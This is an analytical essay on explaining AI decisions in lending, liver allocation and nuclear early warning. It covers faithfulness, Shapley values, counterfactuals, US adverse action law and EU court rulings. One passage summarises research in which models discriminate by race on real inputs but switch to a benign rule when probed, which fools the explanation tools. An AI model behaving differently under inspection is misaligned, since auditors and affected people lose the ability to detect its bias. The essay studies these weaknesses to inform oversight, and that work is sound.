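# Explaining AI decisions in nuclear command and organ allocation: what standard the stakes require

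## What an explanation of a model's decision is for

An explanation of a model's decision is meant for someone who will use it for a particular purpose, and it tells them why the model gave a certain output. The model may be a formula with five terms or a neural network with billions of parameters. Researchers have worked on such explanations since the rule-based expert systems of AI's early decades, and the field is now called explainable AI. Lawyers took up the subject when the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Much of the work since then has dealt with credit, hiring and criminal justice. Organ allocation and nuclear warning also need explanations, and the stakes are higher because a mistake can kill people and cannot be undone.

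A lender's model scores an application below the cut-off, and the lender refuses the loan. A formula ranks two patients for a donor liver, and the patient with the higher score receives it. A warning system labels a cluster of sensor readings as a missile launch, and the officer on duty has a few minutes to say whether the launch is real.

No single explanation would serve everyone who needs one. The loan applicant needs to know whether the lender had her facts right and what she could change before she applies again. The patient who did not get the liver also needs to know whether the facts were right, but advice about next time is of little use to him because he cannot choose his blood results. His surgeon needs to know what the formula leaves out, since she can see things about him that are not in any database. The officer quickly needs grounds for believing or disbelieving the warning.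 Others, such as the authority that approved the liver formula or a commission of inquiry into a false alarm, will have different questions later.

### What is in use today

Lenders routinely use models to score applicants. Organ allocation also uses models, though simple ones. An allocation score is a number, computed by a published formula, that ranks patients for a donor organ. Statisticians fit these formulas, which are not neural networks, to the records of earlier patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, has used an allocation score to rank adult patients for livers since 2018, and American policy uses its own scores for livers and lungs. The score determines who is offered the organ, and the surgeon then decides whether to accept it for that patient.

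There is no public evidence that any nuclear state lets a machine-learning model authorise a launch. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that this decision must stay with humans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Models are used earlier, in warning and in advice to the people who decide. Both uses are decision support, in which a system provides information or ranks options and a person decides. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and orders from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in the American NC3 alone.

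*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting the results. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. A newer Pentagon call for proposals, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed in September 2026. It sought AI software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data on space and missile threats, and required outputs with "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". It also required the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival.

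It is hard to tell how far AI has been adopted in nuclear systems themselves. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 interview, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is for now "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes faster adoption, with AI entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens. It relies on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, which are better evidence of intentions than of working systems. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, relied on technical, media and industry reports to compare China, India and the United States because clear official information was lacking.

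### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own formula or rules show how it reached each output. A lender might add ten points for each year in a job, subtract thirty for each missed payment and refuse any total below a hundred, so anyone with the form could redo the sum by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that an interpretable model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in American courts that takes more than 130 inputs. But even a model made of readable rules can be hard to understand. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that a decision tree that splits on one quantity at a time cannot represent the boundary $y = x$ directly. Such a tree needs a long series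 of thresholds to approximate a rule as simple as "approve when income exceeds debt", and that series is about as informative to a reader as the weights of a neural network.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. For example, an analyst might fit a short list of rules to the outputs of a lender's neural network and present those rules as the network's reasons.

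One common type of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output: "missed payments lowered this score by 40 points and income lowered it by 20". Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a well-known way to calculate these shares. An attribution identifies the inputs that mattered but often doesn't show how the model used them.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Given a model $f$ and an application $x$ with $f(x) = \text{refuse}$, the method searches for an $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible with $f(x') = \text{approve}$. Somebody has to choose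 what "close" means, and several counterfactuals may be true of the same refusal. The method appeals to lenders because the search needs only the model's outputs, so nobody has to examine its internal workings.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. If a model refused an applicant because of her postcode, the explanation "your income was too low" is unfaithful, even if it sounds convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call sounding convincing "plausibility" and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on it. An explanation can also be unfaithful when it matches the model's outputs. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most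 of the predictions and wrongly attribute them to race, which the first model never used.

Rudin argues that every post-hoc account of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an account that was right everywhere would be the model itself. If the explanations agree with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that researchers will probably never achieve perfect faithfulness, but conclude that they should measure degrees of it for particular tasks and regions of the input. They add that claims that a model is interpretable also need testing. The disagreement over how faithful an explanation must be depends on whether the person who receives it can find out when it is wrong.

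### Who uses it, and to do what

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives four audiences from legal requirements: data scientists, operators, the people affected, and a combined group of regulators, judges and auditors. A slightly different division works better for organ allocation and nuclear command. It omits data scientists, who use explanations for debugging, and separates the overseer, who approves or withdraws a system, from the investigator, who reconstructs what happened in one case.

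The person affected uses an explanation to contest the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define this as having enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which means learning how to get a better decision in future. Counterfactuals suit recourse but help much less with contesting, because they are poor at exposing errors in the data. "With £45,000 you would have got the loan" does not help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's default. Such errors can be common. If each of 130 entries on a form independently has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic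 Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of challenge and finds that explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the lower two. The higher levels need other evidence, such as equally good models disagreeing about the case. Contesting hardly applies to nuclear warning, because the people at risk from a false alarm would learn of it after the event, if at all.

The operator has to decide whether to rely on this output now. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim as "appropriate trust", which means believing the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. The constant danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists it among the hazards of AI in NC3. An operator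 also needs to know what the model did not take into account. Rudin notes that COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges who add that factor by hand do not know whether the score already includes it. A surgeon or warning officer with knowledge from outside the system likewise needs to know whether the output already reflects it.

An explanation that helps an operator can mislead everyone else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its decisions by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust decisions explained by punctuation, and their own decisions would improve, even though every explanation misdescribes what the model did.

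The overseer's decision covers thousands of future outputs, so the overseer needs to know the model's overall error rates, the conditions under which they hold, and the groups for whom they are worse. Huang and Grote observe that the burden of proof shifts here. An applicant who contests a refusal must find the error herself, but developers and the authorities that use a model must show that it is reliable.

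An investigator needs a true account of how the model reached its decision. Sheh and Monteath say this of forensic and compliance work in general, and add that a user may be unable to tell such an account from a later rationalisation. They also want the history of the model. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will need more than a map of the pixels that mattered. They will also ask what in the training data produced the mistake and where else it will recur. When the explanation was recorded matters as much. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, draws on American administrative law, under which courts review an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones. Applied to a model, this rule requires an audit trail, recorded at the time of the decision, from which an outsider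 can reconstruct it.

### One decision or the whole model, a reason or a justification

A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all cases. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a rejected loan as its example of the local kind and assigns the detection of bias to the global kind. Local explanations can all be true and still fail to reveal a bias. Suppose a lender's model deducts forty points from everyone in one district. The lender could truthfully tell each refused applicant there that a higher income would have secured the loan, because it would have made up for the deduction. Somebody would discover the deduction only by examining the model as a whole.

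A reason explains why the model gave an output, while a justification explains why the rule behind that output is the right one to use. (Sheh and Monteath call any explanation of a single decision a justification.) Huang and Grote mention models that use health costs as a stand-in for health needs. From a faithful explanation, a patient would learn, correctly, that her low past costs gave her a low score, but this would not answer her real objection, that cost is the wrong thing to measure. European Union law also separates the two questions. Brandes reports that the Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, distinct from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

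When a score determines who gets an organ, an explanation serves more to justify the decision. If the formula is public and the arithmetic is correct, a patient can know exactly why the liver went to someone else and still dispute whether urgency or expected benefit should have counted for more, a dispute that no explainable AI method settles.

### Features of a setting that can change the standard

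Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt those whose errors have no serious consequences, and those so well studied and validated in real use that people trust their output, such as aircraft collision avoidance. High stakes alone therefore do not make an explanation necessary. How demanding the standard should be depends largely on five features of the setting.

| | Refused loan | Liver offered to another patient | Missile warning |
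|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The lender can reconsider | A later offer may come, or come too late | Nobody can recall a launched missile |
| Time to check | Days or weeks | Hours | Minutes |
| Similar decisions | Very many | Hundreds or thousands a year in one country | Many launches and alerts, no nuclear missile attack |
| Truth afterwards | Repayment, but only for those who got a loan | Survival, but never under the other choice | Clear, but perhaps only after the time to act |
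| Secrecy | Often a trade secret | Public formula, private patient data | Classified |

People can use an explanation to correct a reversible decision after it is made, but if the decision is irreversible, the operator or the overseer needs the explanation beforehand. If an explanation takes ten minutes to understand, the operator can't use it to check a decision due in five. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) found no work with real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. The less time the operator has, the more they must rely on what the overseer established in advance.

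When an overseer can check many similar decisions against the truth afterwards, a good track record can stand in for part of the explanation. Huang and Grote require that the test set be large enough and that the cases in use resemble those in the test. Detecting a launch can meet these conditions to some degree, because sensors have recorded many launches, but recognising a nuclear attack cannot. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, from incompleteness, where something is missing from the way the designers posed the problem and error bars don't account for it. Their example of uncertainty is the estimated position of a missile. Judging whether a launch is a threat can be incomplete in this way, because it depends, as Agahi notes, on a political and military context that an AI system may lack. A confidence score for the detection is therefore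 little help in judging whether the launch is an attack.

Secrecy limits who can compare an explanation with the model. Wachter and colleagues note that a lender may withhold detail to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, or to keep applicants from gaming the system. A regulator can still demand to see the lender's model. With a classified warning system, only people with clearance can compare the two, and they may well work for the government that operates the system.

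## Credit refusals: the reasons a lender must give

An American lender that refuses someone credit must give reasons, whether it used a ten-line scorecard or a neural network. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against lending discrimination that Congress widened in 1976, and from Regulation B, which turns the Act into detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has administered Regulation B since 2011. The letter sent to the applicant is called an adverse action notice.

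### What the notice must contain

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. The agency has since withdrawn the circular, but the rules it quotes are still in force. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

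Regulation B requires the reasons to be "specific". A lender may not write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards, or that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Both statements could be true of every refusal, so she would learn nothing from them. If the lender refuses her automatically because she has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

The notice must also give the "principal" reasons, those that contributed most to the refusal. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number but states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may not omit a principal reason because it seems odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for her low score, the lender must list "age of automobile", even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

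The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the law in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons, but a lender that ticks the closest one when its real reason is not listed has not complied. The requirement also applies to decisions that combine a score with human judgement. Some lenders refuse applicants with low scores, approve those with high scores and have an employee review the rest. If the employee refuses an application, the CFPB requires reasons from both the score and the employee's review.

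An accurate notice can still contain very little information. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence". The applicant in effect receives a feature attribution without the numerical scores.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal rests on a credit report. The lender must tell the applicant which agency supplied the report, that she can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days, and that she can dispute errors in it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* sets out these duties. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's default can read "delinquent credit obligations" in her notice, send for the report and find the mistake. A notice under one law does not replace the notice required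 by the other. The lender may also have to disclose the main factors behind her credit score, but these may differ from its reasons for refusing her.

In 1976, Congress wanted the stated reasons to help correct mistakes, show applicants how to improve their credit, and deter discrimination. American courts have since reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. This deterrent would work even if no applicant ever acted on a notice, because it affects the lender's behaviour before the notice is sent.

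### How the choice of average changes the reasons

Even with a simple model, a lender has some choice about which reasons to give. Take a scorecard with two factors and a pass mark of 100. Applicants can get up to 100 points for credit use, which is the share of their available credit they have drawn, and up to 60 for length of credit history. Drawing less credit scores more points. An applicant gets 20 points for credit use and 10 for history, so her total is 30 and the lender refuses her.

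To find the main reason, the lender has to measure how far she fell short of some point of comparison on each factor. Applicants as a whole average 55 on both factors. Suppose that those who only just pass average 62 on credit use and 40 on history, because many are young people who make up for a short history with low balances.

| Measured from | Shortfall on credit use | Shortfall on history | First reason |
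|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum | 100 − 20 = 80 | 60 − 10 = 50 | Credit use |
| The average of all applicants | 55 − 20 = 35 | 55 − 10 = 45 | History |
| The average of those who just passed | 62 − 20 = 42 | 40 − 10 = 30 | Credit use |

In its commentary, the CFPB lists both averages as acceptable methods. A lender may use the distance from the maximum, which is not listed, only if the results are "substantially similar" to those of a listed method. For this applicant, the distance from the maximum gives the same order as one average and the opposite order to the other.

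Two lenders with the same scorecard and the same customers could therefore send her notices with different first reasons, and both notices would be lawful in form. With only two factors, the lenders would probably list both, and only the order would differ. On a scorecard with a dozen factors, the choice of average can also determine which four the notice lists.

The order matters because the two reasons call for different remedies. She could cut her credit use within months by paying off her cards, while a longer history takes years. She is 70 points short of the pass mark and a perfect history would add only 50, so waiting alone could not have got her the loan. Lower credit use could have, if it had brought her to 90 points out of 100. A notice that put history first would comply with Regulation B but lead her to the wrong remedy. Neither of the CFPB's methods involves checking which change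 would have altered the decision, as a counterfactual explanation would.

This trouble arises because an attribution of this kind measures each factor against a baseline that somebody has to choose. Opacity is not the cause, since anyone can redo the sums. A lender that uses a neural network faces the same choice, and its method for attributing the score may also be unreliable.

### Which American rules are in force

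The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, both of which it has withdrawn. In the first, Circular 2022-03, it stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model. In a footnote, the agency noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender that relies on them must check that the approximation is accurate. It warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

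The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), addressed whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist in the sample forms when none of the listed reasons fits. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarizes the answer as "in many circumstances, no".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), published on 12 May 2025. A law firm's running list, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, still showed them as withdrawn in April 2026. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and gave general reasons for it. It wanted to issue less guidance and lower compliance costs, and it was cutting its enforcement to what statute requires. It did not single out either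 circular as a misreading of the law.

Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duties they interpreted, which come from Congress and Regulation B. Lenders must still accurately describe the factors they actually scored, and a lender that cannot tell which factors its neural network scored against an applicant would struggle to do that. But lenders no longer have a plain official statement of this point, and they have less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue them over it. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general keep their own powers.

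*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article, reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. Liput, who runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, has most likely misdated Circular 2022-03, which his summary closely matches. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page shows no circular from 2026, although the page may not cover circulars at all. A new circular of this kind would also be unusual given the agency's policy of avoiding guidance.

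The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 through its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), with an effective date of 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and adds conditions for lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. It also ends liability under ECOA for disparate impact, which arises when a policy that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group without good justification. It does not change the section on adverse action notices, and a revised comment restates lenders' duty to notify people they turn away from special programmes.

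The end of disparate-impact liability under ECOA still matters for explanations, because it removes a reason to look at the model as a whole. Accurate notices to individual applicants would not reveal the forty-point deduction for living in one district. Under the old rule, someone could have challenged that deduction for its effects, but an ECOA challenge must now show that the lender meant the district to stand in for race or another protected characteristic. In its discussion of rural borrowers, the CFPB accepts that lenders may now put less effort into reviewing neutral policies like this one, though the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still give them reasons to review them. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the new rule in federal court.

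### The European judgments

In the European Union, a similar duty comes from data protection law. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the Court of Justice have settled much of how these rules apply to credit scores.

The first case is *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), from December 2023. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined its method but withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise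 the applicant might get no explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, the notice to a refused applicant must state that the credit reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it, so the applicant must get them from the lender.

*SCHUFA* bears on decision support generally. On the Court's reasoning, a score can count as the decision even when a person acts last, if that person relies on it heavily enough. An advisory system whose recommendations people nearly always follow would therefore be hard to distinguish from one that decides. However, the GDPR does not cover national security, so it gives no rights over a missile warning.

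*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

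The Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, and it would have served the applicant with 30 points better than a list of principal reasons. She would have learned that lower credit use alone could have got her the loan and that a longer history alone could not. That answer does not depend on any average. The American duty is wider in other ways. It covers refusals by human loan officers as well as by machines, and the lender must notify the applicant without waiting for her to ask. (The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for credit-scoring systems.)

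### Why so little can be enough for a loan

A list of four factors with no numbers is a modest explanation, but it can be adequate for credit because the applicant has other ways to fix the problem. She can dispute an error in her file and apply again, or pay down balances that are too high. Even if the notice points her to the wrong factor, the usual result is a delay of some months and another refusal, and a different lender with a different scorecard may accept her in the meantime.

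Lenders also find out how their models perform. The CFPB expects a lender with a statistically validated scoring system to review it periodically, for instance by checking what share of borrowers in each score band fell behind on their payments. This check leaves out refused applicants, but it shows whether borrowers with higher scores fall behind less often, which an explanation of an individual decision could not show.

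Most of this fails for a patient waiting for a liver. A 30-day notice may reach him after his death, so someone has to find any error in his record before the organ goes to another patient. Where a formula gives weight to urgency, he may be able to raise his score only by becoming more ill. He cannot turn to a second organisation with a different formula. Hospitals can still follow patients after transplant, and statisticians can compare their survival with what the formula predicted.

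Missile warnings don't have even that record for real attacks. If leaders launch in response to a false alarm, they can't correct the data and decide again, as a lender can when an applicant reapplies.

One purpose of the credit notice still applies despite these changes. People who know they must state their reasons accurately may avoid reasons they could not defend, and this is as true of the designers of a liver formula or a warning system as it is of a lender. This only works if somebody with authority reads the reasons and can check them.

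This account may make credit notices seem more informative than they are. The CFPB withdrew its circulars without claiming that lenders had solved the problem they described. DS News, a mortgage trade publication, reported in 2023 that the agency was concerned some lenders might be ticking boxes on the sample forms while their models used large datasets, some possibly harvested from consumer surveillance. An applicant refused because of her shopping habits could then receive a notice that cites her income. The CFPB gave no figure for how often this happens, so its warning doesn't support the claim that notices are "often inadequate". But the two-factor scorecard shows that a notice can mislead an applicant even when the lender follows the commentary exactly.

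The objection is right about the notices, and it further weakens the case for copying them elsewhere. If consumer credit works tolerably well even though many of its explanations are poor, then the chance to reapply and the repayment record have probably contributed more to that than the explanations have. A hospital or military command that adopted only the notice would be copying the weakest part of the system.

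## Tests of explanations produced after the decision

A lender that scores applicants with a neural network needs a post-hoc method to produce its list of principal reasons, and the CFPB warned that the lender may be unable to check those reasons. Some researchers test such explanations by comparing them with the model, to see whether they are faithful and how much they reveal. Others give users wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and count how many notice the error.

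### Shapley values and a two-sensor alarm

Lloyd Shapley published his values in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. To explain a model, an analyst treats the inputs as the players and the output as the proceeds. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and a baseline replaces the rest. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the Shapley value of input $i$ as

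$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the output when input $i$ joins the inputs already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is the average change in the output from switching input $i$ from baseline to actual, taken over every order in which the analyst could switch the inputs. Its appeal is that it is the only attribution method that satisfies a certain list of reasonable conditions. For example, an input that never changes the output must get zero, and the values of all the inputs must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

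Suppose an alarm has two sensors, A and B. Each reports either a signal or nothing, and the baseline is no signal. The output is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't. Both sensors report a signal and the alarm sounds. The sensors can be switched on in only two orders, A first or B first.

| Rule inside the alarm | A's contribution if switched on first | A's contribution if switched on second | Shapley value of A |
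|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds only if both sensors report | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | ½ |
| Sounds if either sensor reports | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | ½ |

Sensor B also gets ½, so the duty officer sees "A one half, B one half" under both rules, even though the rules behave differently when a sensor fails. If B goes dead during a real attack, only the second rule gives a warning. If B instead reports a signal that isn't there, only the second rule raises a false alarm.

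The explanation is faithful in both cases because it states the average correctly, but averaging removes the information the officer needs. A counterfactual explanation would have kept that information by showing that the alarm would have been cancelled under the first rule if one sensor had been silent, and under the second only if both had been.

A more realistic baseline hardly helps to tell the two rules apart. SHAP, the most widely used software for these values, usually fills in the missing inputs with values from the data. If each sensor independently gives a signal in 1 per cent of readings, A's share is about 0.500 under the first rule and 0.490 under the second. The gap reflects only how often each rule sounds the alarm on average.

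Shapley values can also assign a nonzero value to an input that made no difference to the decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone except applicants who have missed a payment and have no guarantor, and the four combinations of these two facts are equally common. An applicant who has missed a payment but has a guarantor gets her loan. Having a guarantor is enough for approval, yet the Shapley values are +⅜ for the guarantor and −⅛ for the missed payment. The −⅛ is defensible because missed payments lower the approval rate among applicants in general. But it doesn't reflect any effect on her own approval, since she would also have got the loan with no missed payments.

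*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant input can get a value of zero. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that such misleading values arise for arbitrarily many yes-or-no functions. Both papers concern exact Shapley values, so calculating them more accurately would not fix the problem.

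### What an explanation rules out

The earlier tests of faithfulness looked for particular failures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's output. When the network's learned weights were replaced with random numbers, the highlighting from some methods barely changed, so those methods can't have been describing what the network had learned. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) exploited the fact that both methods probe a model with artificially altered inputs. Its models discriminated by race on real data but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial, so the explanations could show the harmless rule. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular methods often give different answers about which inputs mattered most to the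 same output.

Disagreement between explanation methods is most troubling when the person supplying the explanation has a stake in the result. A lender facing a lawsuit could run several methods and send the applicant the least embarrassing explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues on legal, philosophical and technical grounds that these methods are unsuitable for meeting legal duties to explain. The methods can also fail when used honestly. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artefacts they had planted in the data. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would expose the artefact to a user who, like anyone inspecting a real model, didn't know what to look for, and the results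 were discouraging.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result about what a person can learn about a model from an explanation of one output. Her prior knowledge is represented as a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be. She may know only that the model is a decision tree, or also that the tree has at most three levels of questions. When she sees the output for her case, she can discard every function that would have given a different output, which leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. When she then receives the explanation, she can also discard every function that would have come with a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

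If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. "The model refused you because its answer was no" is perfectly faithful and rules out nothing. But an explanation might also rule out a few odd functions and leave everything of interest open, so the paper sets a stricter test. An explanation is informative only if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is strictly less flexible than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, where the measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity:

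$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{s_1\,g(x_1) + \dots + s_n\,g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

To calculate it, draw $n$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at random, label each case $s_i = +1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, and find the function in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is how well that function matches them, on average. If the set can match every possible sequence of labels, it places no limit on how the model treats those cases. If it matches random labels just as well after the explanation as before, she has learned nothing of substance about how the model treats anyone else.

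The proofs hold even when the explanations are calculated exactly and the provider is honest. They cover four types of explanation: gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input; SHAP; anchors, which are simple rules defining a region of similar cases that mostly have the same output; and counterfactuals.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if |
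|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or no closer case has a different outcome |

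The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP samples the model's behaviour across much of the data. The proof relies on the fact that SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one input value exactly with the case in question. A deep enough tree can assign any output to a tiny region around any other case without changing either quantity. An applicant could therefore have exact SHAP values for her refusal and still be unable to deduce how the model would treat the next applicant. The same is true of models that add up one contribution per input, if each contribution can be arbitrarily complicated, even though SHAP recovers those contributions correctly.

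Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer guarantees something more. They find it "hard to imagine" that such methods in their current form are appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including those under the EU's AI Act. The developer could guarantee that the model is simple, or that the explanation is locally stable, meaning that it changes only slightly between neighbouring cases. A guarantee of local stability makes a gradient explanation informative for any function with bounded gradients. A counterfactual becomes informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, but the search methods used in practice don't provide this guarantee.

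The theorems cover everything a model might be, but training rarely produces anything as wild as the functions in the proofs. The paper also acknowledges that the definition establishes only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is. In the alarm example, an officer might know that the alarm follows one of four rules: A alone, B alone, both, or either. "One half each" eliminates the first two, so the explanation is informative by this definition, but it doesn't distinguish "both" from "either", which is the distinction that matters. Being informative is a minimum requirement, and the methods don't guarantee it for a complicated model of unknown shape, which is what a warning system built on a neural network would be to most people outside it.

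Collecting many explanations and comparing them may not make up for this. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only individual decisions and the explanation attached to each. Each explanation covers a small region around one case, so the auditor needs other cases in that region to test it. When the model has many inputs, the regions become so small that she has practically no chance of finding enough of them. The paper's remedy is to give a third-party auditor access to the model itself, or even to its training data, but she then no longer depends on the explanations.

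### Whether people notice that the model is wrong

An explanation that fails these tests might still benefit an operator if it helped her catch mistakes. It would have to counter a strong tendency to follow wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

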